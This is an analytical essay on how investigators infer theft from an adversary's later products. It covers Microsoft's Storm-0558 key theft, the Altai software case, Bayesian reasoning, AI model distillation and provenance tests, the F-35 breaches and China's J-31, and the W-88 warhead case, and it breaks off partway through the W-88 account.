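# Inferring what an adversary stole from its later weapons and products

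## How reasoning from a product back to a theft works

After a break-in, an organisation often cannot tell from its own records what the intruders copied. Copying leaves the original in place, and the relevant computer logs may never have existed or may be gone by the time anyone looks. Investigators can also compare the aircraft, weapon, program or AI model that a suspected thief later builds with the victim's, and reason backward from the similarities to a theft. The best-known example is probably the resemblance between the American F-35 fighter and China's J-31, but people have tried the same reasoning on a nuclear warhead, submarines, commercial software and, more recently, AI models. The method sometimes works very well, but it also goes wrong in fairly predictable ways, mostly because engineers who face the same problem tend to build similar things even without copying.

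A 2023 break-in at Microsoft is an unusually clear example. In May and June, a hacking group with links to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into the email of more than 500 people and 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major cyber incidents, describes what followed in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The State Department noticed the intrusion only because it paid extra for a log that ordinary customers did not get. Microsoft then found that the intruders were logging in with tokens, digital passes that identify a user, and that these tokens were signed with a secret Microsoft key from 2016. Only Microsoft's identity system should have issued such tokens, and it had not issued these, so somebody else had the key.

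Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, some as remote as a quantum computer able to break the encryption, but nine months later it still did not know how or when the key was stolen. In September 2023 it had published a most probable explanation, that the key leaked through a crash dump (a file a computer saves when it fails), but it later conceded that it had found no crash dump containing the key. When the Board reported, it was still not known whether the group had taken other keys as well.

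The forged tokens are about as strong as this kind of evidence gets, since nobody without the key could realistically have made them. A fighter aircraft or a language model is weaker evidence of theft, because a rival could develop one in many ways.

### Three questions that accusations tend to merge

An accusation that rests on resemblance usually contains three separate questions:

1. Did the intruder take anything?
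2. What did the intruder take?
3. Did the rival use it in this product?

Microsoft's tokens show that there was a theft and that the thief used the key, but they show only part of what the thief took. In other cases, answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An intelligence service can copy large numbers of files that no engineer ever opens. A company can also sell stolen work without knowing it, as happened in the dispute behind *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992), a software copyright ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In January 1984 a programmer named Claude Arney left Computer Associates for a competitor, Altai, and took the source code of a component called ADAPTER. He used it to write a similar component, OSCAR, and about 30% of OSCAR's code came from ADAPTER. The trial court accepted that nobody else at Altai knew,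 including the friend who had recruited him and worked in the next office. Altai apparently learned of the copying from the lawsuit. The presence of ADAPTER's code in OSCAR therefore did not prove that Altai had set out to steal it.

Forensic scientists have a similar rule. Balding, Fenton and colleagues (2017) warn in *Twelve Guiding Principles and Recommendations for Dealing with Quantitative Evidence* that evidence about whether a particular shoe left a mark may not help a court decide whether the suspect was at the scene, let alone is guilty. They add that people take "match" to mean "of the same origin", when it means only that two items have the same measured characteristics within an agreed tolerance.

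Good evidence that a rival used the data establishes the theft, because the rival must have obtained the data to use it. Failure to find such evidence does little to rule out a theft, since the rival may have taken the data and ignored it, learned from it without copying it, or put it into something that nobody outside has seen.

### What else could explain the likeness

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a methods guide for intelligence analysts, recommends writing down every reasonable explanation before judging any of them. Analysts who start with a favourite explanation find plenty of evidence for it and don't notice that most of that evidence fits the other explanations just as well. A suspicious product has at least six possible explanations other than theft.

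The rival may have developed the design independently. It may have worked from published research, including patents, conference talks and open-source code. It may have lawfully bought a licence or a component, and if both firms use the same supplier, identical parts will appear in both products. It may have hired people who knew how the original worked, which is legal in itself, though Arney's case shows how easily it can become theft. It may have taken apart a captured or purchased example. Or it may have stolen the design from someone else, such as a subcontractor or an ally of the victim. A victim that overlooks this last possibility could spend years fixing the wrong security weakness.

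In AI, published research and hired staff are especially important alternative explanations to theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the techniques behind AI progress are held in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a casual conversation or a visible screen. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A sudden jump in quality is therefore poor evidence of theft, because a laboratory that picks up a few good ideas can improve quickly without access to anyone else's model.

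*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* separates explanations that are unproven from those that evidence contradicts, and keeps the unproven ones under consideration. A missing purchase record therefore does not rule out a purchase, nor does a lack of traces rule out theft, since a competent thief leaves few. The explanations can also all be partly true. A state aircraft programme might steal some drawings, hire foreign engineers and work out the rest itself. Whether it stole the design then has no single answer, so investigators do better to ask about one subsystem at a time.

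### Functional and arbitrary resemblance

Arbitrary resemblances are much stronger evidence of theft than functional ones. A functional resemblance is one that the task itself tends to produce. Stealth aircraft from separate design teams, for example, have similar outlines because radar waves bounce off all of them in the same way. An arbitrary resemblance is one in details that serve no purpose and that separate developers would rarely both produce, such as the copied mistakes that exposed several software companies.

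*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* illustrates the difference with a fever. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause a fever. Functional resemblance is similarly weak evidence of theft, because most of the alternatives explain it nearly as well.

The second half of the Altai dispute depended on this point. Once Altai knew what Arney had done, it locked away his copy of ADAPTER and assigned the rewrite to eight programmers who had not worked on the original OSCAR. Six months later they had a version with no ADAPTER code in it. Computer Associates argued that the new program still infringed its copyright because the structure remained similar. It lost that claim, even though the trial court assumed that Altai had had access to ADAPTER. The Second Circuit reasoned that programmers aim for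 efficiency and that a given task has few efficient solutions, so a shared efficient structure "may as likely lead to an inference of independent creation" as to one of copying. It told courts to set aside elements that are dictated by efficiency, imposed by outside constraints (the computer's specifications, compatibility with other programs, industry habits) or in the public domain, and to compare what is left.

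The court was deciding what copyright protects, not who copied whom, but its filter is useful for both questions. In this case, the idea of building OSCAR around a separate interface component did come from ADAPTER. Arney had proposed it to his new employer without saying where he got it. A functional resemblance can therefore result from copying and still be nearly worthless as evidence of it, because honest programmers could well have arrived at the same design.

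Investigators also need to check similarities that seem arbitrary. A detail that looks pointless may follow a standard they have never heard of, and two firms can pick up the same mistake from the same textbook or purchased component.

### Putting numbers on a resemblance

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, gives the form that forensic statisticians use:

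posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds of the theft hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are its odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the theft hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

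The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose investigators estimate from what they know of a breach that there is a 20% chance the intruders took the data for one subsystem of an aircraft. The rival's aircraft then appears, and its version of the subsystem looks and performs much like the original. Such a likeness turns up in 80% of theft cases, but also in 60% of cases without theft. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33, which moves the odds of theft from 1 to 4 to 1 to 3. A likeness that might look damning in photographs therefore raises the probability of theft only from 20% to 25%.

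Now suppose someone examines the subsystem and finds a drafting error from the original. Such an error turns up in 30% of theft cases (many thieves would correct it, or never use that drawing) and in only 0.1% of cases without theft. The error is therefore 300 times as likely if there was a theft, which raises the odds of theft from 1 to 3 to 100 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. The table shows the effect each finding would have by itself.

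| Finding | Probability if the rival took the data | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Effect on a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional likeness | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | rises to 25% |
| Copied error | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | rises to about 99% |
| No copied error after a search | 70% | 99.9% | 0.70 | falls to about 15% |

The bottom row is easy to forget. A clean search is evidence of innocence, but weak evidence.

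The copied error is strong evidence mainly because it is assumed to appear in only 0.1% of innocent cases, a figure that usually nobody has measured in real cases. If a common supplier could have passed the same error to both firms, so that it would appear in 3% of innocent cases, the ratio drops to 10 and the 20% prior rises only to about 71%. With the original 0.1% figure but a prior of 1%, the copied error alone leads to about 75%. Balding and colleagues advise trying a range of priors when there are no good data to fix one, and a single confident percentage published without doing so deserves some suspicion.

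They also warn against treating connected pieces of evidence as independent. An analyst might list ten functional likenesses between two aircraft and give each a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Multiplied together, the ratios come to nearly 18, which raises a 20% probability of theft to 82%. But a single requirement, such as a low radar reflection, may have produced most of the ten likenesses, in which case together they provide little more evidence than one.

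Another mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, is to read the likelihood ratio as the final odds. Cuellar illustrates it with a murder case, altered for privacy, in which police found a zipper pull tab in the defendant's backyard that was consistent with the victim's jacket. She supposes that 5 million pull tabs in the state would fit and guesses that 500 million would not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 101. But if the tab was equally likely to be any of those 505 million, the prior odds that it came from the jacket are about 1 in 505 million, and the posterior odds are still only about 1 in 5 million. That prior is surely too low, since a tab in a suspect's yard is hardly a random draw from all the zippers in the state. The example still shows that a ratio of 101 means little without a justified prior.

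### Model weights and distillation

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, often many billions of them. Training usually starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step until the model performs well. Anyone who holds the finished weights can run or modify the model, and a thief can copy them because they are a digital file. Distillation, by contrast, uses a model's outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as training a second model on the outputs of a first. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. In adversarial distillation, an outsider puts questions to the model, collects the answers and trains on them, often in breach of the developer's terms of use and frequently with no access to anything else. The quality of the resulting model depends partly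 on how many answers the outsider can gather and how much computing power it has.

The two routes can produce models that behave alike but have different weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) counts two models as independent if each began from its own random starting weights, even if one later trained on the other's outputs. A derived model, whose training started from another model's weights, is not independent of that model. Derivation is not necessarily theft, since many developers publish their weights for others to build on. Stolen weights also may not end up in a product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make a model, which a rival could then apply to its own.

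### p-values and false positives

Tests of whether two models are related often report a p-value, which is the probability of a likeness at least as strong as the observed one if a starting assumption, called the null hypothesis, were true. The null hypothesis varies between tests, so a small p-value can support different conclusions. Zhu and colleagues compare weights, and their null hypothesis is that the two models came from independent random starts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models (2025)* proposes a test that needs only the models' answers, and its null hypothesis is that the suspect is no closer to the original than an unrelated control model is.

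A false positive is a finding that something was copied when it was made independently. A test that flags any model with a p-value of 0.001 or less will flag about one independent model in a thousand, so someone who screens thousands of models should expect a few false positives.

People often misread the p-value as the probability that the accused is innocent. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculated how much the two can differ. In a well-designed experiment, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of almost 100 in favor of a real effect. Yet if the effect had only a 10% chance of being real beforehand, the risk that the finding is false is still 8%. With the same prior and a p-value of 0.05, the popular threshold, the risk is 76%. These figures are for experiments that compare two averages and don't apply directly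 to AI models, but the risk of a false accusation still depends on the prior.

Comparing two models' weights can give p-values so small that chance is no longer a serious explanation for their similarity. The remaining doubt is about how the second developer got the weights, which a p-value can't resolve.

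## The F-35 breaches and China's J-31 fighter

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Its development programme was called the Joint Strike Fighter. Hackers started breaking into the companies working on it around 2007. In October 2012, a Chinese fighter with a very similar outline made its first flight. Its maker, Shenyang Aircraft Corporation, called it the FC-31, and many Western writers called it the J-31. It has since become the J-35, a carrier aircraft, with a land-based version called the J-35A.

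There is good evidence that the F-35 programme lost a lot of data, but much weaker evidence that this data went into the J-31. Many people still treat the resemblance between the two aircraft as proof that China built the J-31 from stolen plans.

### What the contractors lost

The first detailed public account of the F-35 breaches came from the Wall Street Journal in 2009. According to Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*, the Journal's sources believed intruders had been in the programme's computer systems since at least 2007. The intruders had got in through two or three contractors and copied large amounts of data about the system that diagnoses maintenance problems in flight. They also seemed interested in the aircraft's design, performance and electronics, but apparently did not reach the most sensitive files, on flight controls and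 sensors, because those were on computers with no internet connection.

The intruders' software encrypted the data as it was copied out, so investigators could not tell exactly what was stolen. The Conversation quotes a book on the subject by Shane Harris, who put the loss at several terabytes. That figure is only a rough guide to what was taken, since a terabyte can hold millions of pages of text or a fairly modest collection of large design files.

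More detail emerged in January 2015, when the German magazine Der Spiegel published slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden had leaked. The slides blame China. According to The Diplomat's *New Snowden Documents Reveal Chinese Behind F-35 Hack*, the F-35 items on them include:

- the number and types of modules in the radar
- methods for cooling engine gases
- treatments for leading and trailing edges
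- contour maps of heating on the aft deck, the surface near the exhaust

The 50-terabyte figure often mentioned in accounts of the F-35 losses is the total for all the American networks and programmes on the slides.

The Washington Free Beacon mentions one way the NSA could have known what the intruders had, even if they encrypted everything. Der Spiegel's articles also described how the agency tapped into the networks of foreign intelligence services and copied what those services were collecting from others. If it did that here, it may have seen the files after the thieves decrypted them, which would be far better evidence of what China took than photographs of an aircraft.

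Officials have repeatedly denied that the programme lost classified data. In 2009 a Lockheed official first called reports of successful attacks incorrect, then said only that the company knew of no breach of classified information. In 2015 the F-35 programme office gave a similar reply about the NSA slides (The Washington Times, 2015). China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

The American denials may well be true, but they leave out a great deal, because plenty of useful engineering data is commercially secret or export-controlled without being classified. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisitions, told senators in 2013 that the theft of unclassified information was "a major problem for us". Each item on the slides carries a "(U)", for unclassified, but The Conversation points out that this mark gives the classification of the line on the slide, and the stolen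 files could have had a different one.

Another breach followed in 2016, at a small Australian contractor with a one-person IT department. Morris (2017), in *Hackers Stole Restricted F-35 Data From an Australian Contractor*, reports that the intruders had access for at least three months and took export-controlled F-35 data. They used China Chopper, a tool popular with Chinese hackers, but Australia named no culprit. The F-35 programme again said that the breach had compromised no classified data. The J-31 had been flying for four years by then, so the Australian files can't have shaped the original aircraft, though they might have helped with the J-35.

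### Su Bin and the flight test plan

The best-documented thefts involved Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who ran a small aviation company. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* describes how he worked with two partners in China from October 2008 until 2014. One partner would break into a company's network and email Su a list of the files there. Su, who knew the industry, marked the files worth stealing, and the partner went back to take them. Su then translated some of the files and helped write reports on their value. In January 2010 he highlighted 146 files and folders in a 1,467-page list of files about the C-17, a Boeing transport aircraft. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and the department's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack US Defense Contractors' Systems* gives his sentence as 46 months.

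The amount of data stolen is uncertain. According to The Register (2014), the FBI's complaint quotes the hackers' claim that they took 630,000 files, or 65 gigabytes, on the C-17 cargo plane. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) gives the claimed number of C-17 files as 85,000. Either way, most of the documented theft concerned the C-17. Investigators estimated that the hackers took about 220 megabytes on the F-22, an older American stealth fighter.

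Su wrote in an email that the stolen material would let China catch up quickly and "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". Writers often quote this line, but Su was trying to sell the data and had every reason to exaggerate its value. A report he edited in November 2011, about a different military project, included a request for support to get more data. His emails are much better evidence of what he took than of what Chinese engineers did with it.

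The filings describe only one F-35 document in detail, a flight test plan. It sets out how many aircraft to build for testing, how many hours to fly them, what instruments to fit and which techniques to use to find the aircraft's limits. John Korstian, the Lockheed engineer responsible for the plan, said it took 59,959 hours of work, roughly 30 years for one person. On 3 May 2012, Su emailed a version that was partly in Chinese.

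Korstian compared that version with the plan he had finalised in August 2001. The English text was the same, but the cover had a different team logo and export number, and there were pictures of a modified Boeing 737 that Lockheed used to test the F-35's electronics. Neither the pictures nor the modified 737 existed in August 2001, so the thieves had probably copied a later edition. Such details can show which document leaked and roughly when it was produced, which cannot be worked out from the angle of a wing.

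Su emailed the plan about six months before the J-31's first flight. By then it was far too late to redesign the airframe, but Shenyang could still have used the plan to organise its own flight tests.

Popular accounts tend to merge these thefts into one. 19FortyFive's *China's J-35 Stealth Fighter Was Built on Stolen F-35 Designs* describes Su as the source of large amounts of F-35 design data. It then cites reports from 2009 as evidence of intrusions that ran until 2014. Su's scheme began in October 2008, so he can't have been responsible for the 2007 intrusions. Whether the two operations shared data or customers in China is unknown. Even in Su's case, the prosecutors concede that they don't know which company's computers some of the files came from.

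### The two aircraft, feature by feature

The table lists the main visible similarities and differences. Most of the similarities are at least partly functional, so they are weak evidence of copying.

| Feature | F-35 and J-31/J-35 | Would stealth or the mission produce it anyway? | What the dates allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Very similar | Partly, though some stealth aircraft look quite different | Lockheed's prototype flew publicly in 2000 |
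| Air inlets | Similar, with a bump in front of each | Largely | China flew this type in 2006 |
| Engines | One in the F-35, two in the Chinese aircraft | This is a difference | Suitable Russian engines were available before 2012 |
| Weapons bays | Both aircraft have them | Yes | Su's group had data on an F-22 missile launcher in April 2010 |
| Sensors | Similar nose window on later Chinese versions, radar hidden | Largely | The F-35's window was visible years earlier |

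Any competent team designing a stealth aircraft would set the edges of the wings and tail at a few shared angles and lean the tail fins outward. Radar detects an aircraft from the pulses that bounce back, and both choices help send those reflections elsewhere. The shared angles concentrate them in a few directions. Leaning the fins outward avoids the right-angled corner between an upright fin and a flat surface, which would send radar straight back to its source.

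Stealth requirements don't determine an aircraft's whole shape. Sandboxx's *The man who stole America's stealth fighter secrets for China*, which argues strongly that China copied the F-35, points to Northrop's YF-23 and Boeing's X-32. Both were stealthy and lost American competitions to Lockheed designs, and neither looks much like an F-35. South Korea and Turkey are building fighters that do look like Lockheed's, but South Korea had Lockheed's help and Turkey was a partner in the F-35 programme until 2019.

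This argument makes it quite likely that Shenyang deliberately followed the F-35's layout, but Shenyang could have done that from photographs, without a break-in. Lockheed's prototype, the X-35, flew in 2000 and the F-35 itself in 2006, and by 2012 anyone could study pictures of the F-35 from every side.

The J-31's shape is also slight evidence against close copying. The F-35 has a wide body partly because one version takes off from short decks and lands vertically, which requires room behind the cockpit for a large fan. The J-31 has no fan and a slimmer body. If it had kept the extra width, that would have looked like a copied mistake. But a sensible engineer with the stolen drawings would have removed the extra width too, so the slimmer body doesn't rule out that Shenyang used them.

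The J-31 and the F-35 have the same type of engine inlet, with a smooth bump that pushes aside the slow air close to the aircraft's body, which can upset a jet engine. Older fighters keep this air out with a gap or plate between the body and the inlet, but gaps and plates reflect radar. Lockheed tested the bump on an F-16 in 1996. China flew inlets of this type in 2006 on the JF-17, a light fighter it developed with Pakistan. That was before the earliest reported intrusion into the F-35 programme, so Shenyang did not need data from those break-ins to build the J-31's inlets.

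The most obvious difference between the two aircraft is their engines. The F-35 has one very powerful engine. China had nothing comparable, and the first J-31 flew with two Russian RD-93 engines, each with less than half the thrust. A second engine changes the structure of the rear fuselage, the weight, the space for fuel and the flow of hot exhaust, so detailed drawings of the F-35's tail would have been of limited use. The general methods for cooling the exhaust might still have been useful.

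**Weapons bays.** Stealth fighters carry bombs and missiles inside because weapons under a wing show up on radar, so the presence of a bay doesn't prove theft. The machinery inside could be much better evidence. In April 2010 Su's partner sent him photographs of a presentation about the F-22's missile launcher, which throws a missile clear of the aircraft. Nicolas DeSimini, who wrote the presentation, told the court that a reader could use it to reverse-engineer much of the work behind the launcher. If a Chinese launcher had the same odd bracket or an identical tolerance that served no purpose, the case for theft would be very strong. But somebody would have to get hold of the launcher to check, which isn't possible at an air show.

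The J-31's radar is hidden behind the nose cone, so photographs can't show how many modules it has. Even if the number matched the F-35's, it would be weak evidence of copying, because engineers place modules roughly half a radar wavelength apart, and antennas of similar size and frequency therefore have similar numbers of them. The software that combines the readings from all the sensors into one picture for the pilot is a better place to look for copying, but it is just as hard for outsiders to inspect.

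### The nose of the J-20

A narrower claim concerns the J-20, a larger Chinese stealth fighter from a different company, Chengdu. It has small wings near the cockpit and is easy to tell apart from an F-35. The first prototype flew in 2011. A revised one appeared in 2014 with modified inlets, reshaped tail fins and a new nose with a many-sided window underneath for an electro-optical sensor. The F-35 has a similar window in the same place, through which it tracks targets in infrared.

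The timing is suggestive, since Su and his partners were active throughout those years. Sandboxx describes the changes as likely results of espionage, although it accepts that published Chinese research accounts for some of them. It also cites a writer who noticed that the new prototype was "F-22 grey", though colour is probably one of the weakest resemblances raised in the debate.

The sensor is not much better evidence of theft. A sensor that looks forward and down belongs under the nose, and flat panes deflect radar better than a round dome. Chengdu's engineers could also see the F-35's window in photographs. The publicly known stolen items do not include this sensor, and the 2009 reports said that the contractors' sensor files were offline. Comparing the optics, detectors and software behind the glass could settle the matter, and the results would be easier to interpret than a comparison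 of the entire aircraft.

### Did the data save China time?

In 2013 Kendall said that the thefts reduce "the costs and lead time of our adversaries" in developing their own designs. This is plausible even if Chinese engineers copied no parts. A test plan shows which problems the Americans expected and how much flight testing they thought each one needed. Performance figures show what is achievable, and a team that knows which approach worked can skip several that did not.

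AIN's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016) also argues from Shenyang's history. The company had mostly built copies of Russian Sukhoi fighters and had shown little sign of being able to design its own, so AIN concludes that foreign data helped it make the big step to a modern stealth fighter. 19FortyFive cites the same history as a reason Shenyang was well placed to build the J-35, since three decades of copying had taught it a great deal. Both can be right, but experience with Russian aircraft could also explain the J-31 without the F-35 files, so the company's record is weaker evidence of theft than AIN suggests.

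It is hard to see where the stolen data saved China much time, if it did. The J-31 first flew in October 2012, and the J-35A entered service in mid-2025, nearly 13 years later. The F-35 went from first flight to first operational squadron in less than nine years, despite notorious delays. The comparison is rough, because Shenyang began the J-31 without a firm military order and later redesigned it heavily. Nobody knows how long the project would have taken without the stolen data, so outsiders can't measure any saving.

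### Gilli and Gilli's argument

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019), an article in *International Security*, is the best-known case against the idea that China could build an equal fighter through theft. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that countries that start late once had an advantage because they could use other people's research without paying for it, as scholars had long assumed, but that this is largely no longer true.

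Their reason is that a modern fighter contains a huge number of parts that have to work together, and a small change to one can cause trouble in several others. Much of the knowledge of how to deal with this exists only in the heads of experienced engineers and the habits of companies and suppliers that have worked together for years, so hackers can't copy it. A country can make good use of stolen files if it already has such an industry. Otherwise it has to build one first, which involves most of the cost it hoped to avoid.

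*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) contrasts Imperial Germany, which built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, with China, which was still struggling in 2019 to bring its fighters up to American standards. The Gillis name stealth, jet engines and aerospace software as the areas where China lagged. They note that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, and they mention the engine trouble of the J-15, an earlier Chinese carrier fighter. The J-31's two Russian engines fit their account well, since Shenyang could photograph the back of an F-35 but couldn't buy or build its engine.

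Horowitz and Pasandideh replied in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal, and the Gillis answered them. The Gillis' argument is hard to judge partly because it combines a modest claim, that stolen data alone won't produce an equal aircraft, with a bold one, that imitation no longer saves time or money. Someone can accept the first and doubt the second, since stolen data that falls far short of a finished fighter may still spare a team some months of work. Kendall's remark was about that kind of saving. Sandboxx makes a related objection, that a Chinese fighter doesn't have to match an American one to be dangerous.

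China has also developed the fighter further since 2019. The J-35A entered service in mid-2025 and is already due for stronger engines, better sensors and more weapons, according to El Español's *China moderniza el caza J-35A tras solo un año en servicio* (2026). The naval J-35 has taken off from and landed on the *Fujian*, an aircraft carrier with electromagnetic catapults. In November 2026 the J-35A went on static display at the Zhuhai air show for the first time, with its manufacturer's badge on the tail instead of the air force's. Sun (2026), in *China's J-35A stealth fighter arrives in Zhuhai for first-ever static display*, takes the badge as a possible sign that the aircraft is for export. Sun writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and describes the aircraft as independently developed. 19FortyFive reports that Shenyang planned to begin mass production in 2026 and to double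 its fighter output within three to five years.

China is also flight-testing a heavier stealth jet, the J-36, and is still refining its design (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights*). No American aircraft in service could have served as its model, which suggests that at least some Chinese teams can now design advanced fighters without a foreign aircraft to copy.

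These developments make the Gillis' forecast of a lasting American lead look less secure. They don't refute the mechanism behind it, because China spent those years building factories, engines and aircraft, which is the experience the Gillis consider necessary. Entering service also doesn't show that the J-35 is as good as an F-35. To judge that, an outsider would need to know its radar reflection, engine reliability and software quality, and China publishes none of these.

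### Missing parts

F-35 technology can reach China through physical parts as well as digital files. In the summer of 2026, a shipment of F-35 parts sent from Australia to the United States for repair ended up in Hong Kong. Decker and Satter (2026), in *Hill investigates after F-35 parts diverted to Hong Kong*, report that it included a cockpit canopy with a thin, transparent coating that absorbs radar. It was not clear why the shipment had changed course or who had the parts. Honrada (2026), in *US F-35 supply-chain leaks aiding and abetting China’s rival J-35*, reports that it also included weapons-bay doors. He also cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that the F-35 programme doesn't know the status of more than a million lost parts.

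The missing canopy can't explain a fighter that was already in service, but it could complicate any later investigation. If a future J-35 has a very similar coating, analysts may not be able to tell from the coating alone whether it came from hacked files, the canopy or China's own research.

### What the shape adds, and what it could never show

The J-31 adds almost nothing to the evidence that intruders took F-35 data, which the NSA slides and the court record establish much better. Its resemblance to the F-35 is more relevant to whether Shenyang used the data, but it raises the odds only slightly, because engineers could have worked out the similar features themselves or seen them in a photograph, and the parts that could reveal copying are hidden from view.

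People find the resemblance convincing largely because they know about the break-ins. Turkey's new fighter also looks like a Lockheed design, but hardly anyone accuses Turkey of hacking. Citing the resemblance as proof that the break-ins gave China its fighter is therefore circular, because it counts the break-ins as evidence twice.

China may also have used the data for purposes other than building a similar aircraft. A map of the heat on the F-35's aft deck would help someone design an infrared sensor or a heat-seeking missile to use against it. Details of its radar modules would help in estimating the radar's range and working out how to jam it. Knowledge of the edge treatments might suggest which radar frequencies they absorb poorly. Kendall said in 2013 that such vulnerabilities were not his main worry, but he was speaking about unclassified data, and the full extent of what the intruders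 took is still unknown.

If China did put the data to such uses, the results would be in its radar software, missile seekers and pilot training. Such uses would be just as likely if the J-31 looked nothing like an F-35. American planners might discover them only in a war, when Chinese missiles hit F-35s more often than expected.

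## The W-88 warhead and China's nuclear tests of the 1990s

Between 1992 and 1996, China tested small nuclear warheads underground at Lop Nur, in the far west of the country. Nobody outside China has seen these warheads, so American analysts had to work out from a distance what they were. Some came to suspect that the warheads used ideas stolen from the W-88, which American Trident submarines carry on their missiles.

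In 1995 the CIA obtained a Chinese document containing secret data about the W-88, so China had almost certainly acquired some American secrets. Officials also concluded that the leak had come from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the warhead, and that the most likely culprit was Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. They had very little evidence for either conclusion. Lee spent nine months in jail, but the government never charged him with spying.

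### What a distant explosion can reveal

A modern thermonuclear warhead has two stages, and the first sets off the second. The W-88's first stage is not round, which helps the warhead fit inside the slim cone that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. Small, light warheads let a country put several on one missile, or one on a missile that a truck can carry and hide. The physicist Richard Garwin writes in *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads* that the cone is narrow mainly for accuracy, because wind pushes a narrow cone off course less.

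Instruments thousands of kilometres away can record the tremor from an underground explosion. Analysts use the tremor to estimate the yield, or explosive power, but the estimate depends on the rock and on how the testers buried the device. For example, American officials say that China held a small secret test in June 2020. Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, quotes an official estimate of 10 tons, which assumes solid rock around the device. He says the yield could have exceeded 400 tons if China muffled the explosion in a large cavity.

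Analysts can't determine a nuclear device's weight or the shape of its parts from the tremor its test causes. The House Select Committee's *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), a chapter of the Cox Report, infers from yields, Chinese testing habits and the missiles then in development that China wanted small, light warheads. Any belief about the shape of the warhead's first stage must have rested on other intelligence, which the government has not published.

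The inference from small warheads to theft depended on a judgment about Chinese scientists. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* (1999) reported that American officials did not think they were advanced enough to build such weapons by themselves. That argument was weak, because China exploded its first nuclear device in 1964 and its first two-stage weapon little more than two years later, which Garwin calls remarkable progress. Harold Agnew, who ran Los Alamos when it developed the W-88, described China's weapons establishment as "extremely competent" in a letter to the editor of The Wall Street Journal, *Looking for Spies in Nuclear Kitchen* (1999).

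The warheads' small size was also a functional resemblance, since any country that wants mobile missiles needs small warheads. A first stage that isn't round is more distinctive, but designers who have to fit a warhead into a narrow cone have a good reason to try one.

### The walk-in

The suspicion grew among a few people connected with Los Alamos. One was John Richter, a veteran weapons scientist who told a hearing that he had spent much of his later career trying to work out what other countries' weapons were like (U.S. Senate, 2001). In April and May 1995, analysts set out their case in two memoranda, and Notra Trulock, the Energy Department's head of intelligence, began gathering experts to check it.

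That same year a Chinese man walked into an American office in Asia with an armful of secret Chinese documents. Intelligence officers call such a volunteer a walk-in. He eventually supplied about 700 documents, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000), and the most important one dealt with the W-88 and five other American warheads. *Cox Report and the Threat from China* (Cirincione, 1999) dates this document to 1988 and describes it as a list of the weapons' characteristics. Most of these, such as weight, yield and accuracy, were easy to find in public sources, but one measurement of the W-88 was not.

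That measurement was better evidence of theft than all the nuclear tests, because China could have developed a small warhead without help but could hardly have worked out a secret measurement of an American one.

The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the man. Nobody has explained why China would steal the data and then reveal the theft. A Justice Department team under the prosecutor Randy Bellows reviewed the affair. *The Predicate*, a heavily censored chapter of the team's report, mentions some theories, ranging from a simple mistake to an attempt to check the data by watching how the Americans reacted.

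If the measurement was both secret and correct, China had it, no matter who decided to pass it on. The document is much less reliable about anything else. Beijing could have chosen what to include, so investigators can't tell from it how much more information China had, and it may have been edited to mislead them about its origin.

The document also could not show that China had used the data in the devices that exploded at Lop Nur, although the House Select Committee wrote that the walk-in's information "definitely confirmed" the suspicions that the tests had raised. The dates are consistent with such use, since the document is from 1988 and the suspicious tests began in 1992.

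### What the experts concluded and what the FBI heard

In the summer of 1995 Trulock's experts met as the Kindred Spirit Analytical Group, named after the case's code name. The group included designers who had built and tested dozens of warheads and intelligence analysts without that experience. One participant divided the room into "voting members and tire kickers". The tire kickers were the staff who sat away from the table and never spoke.

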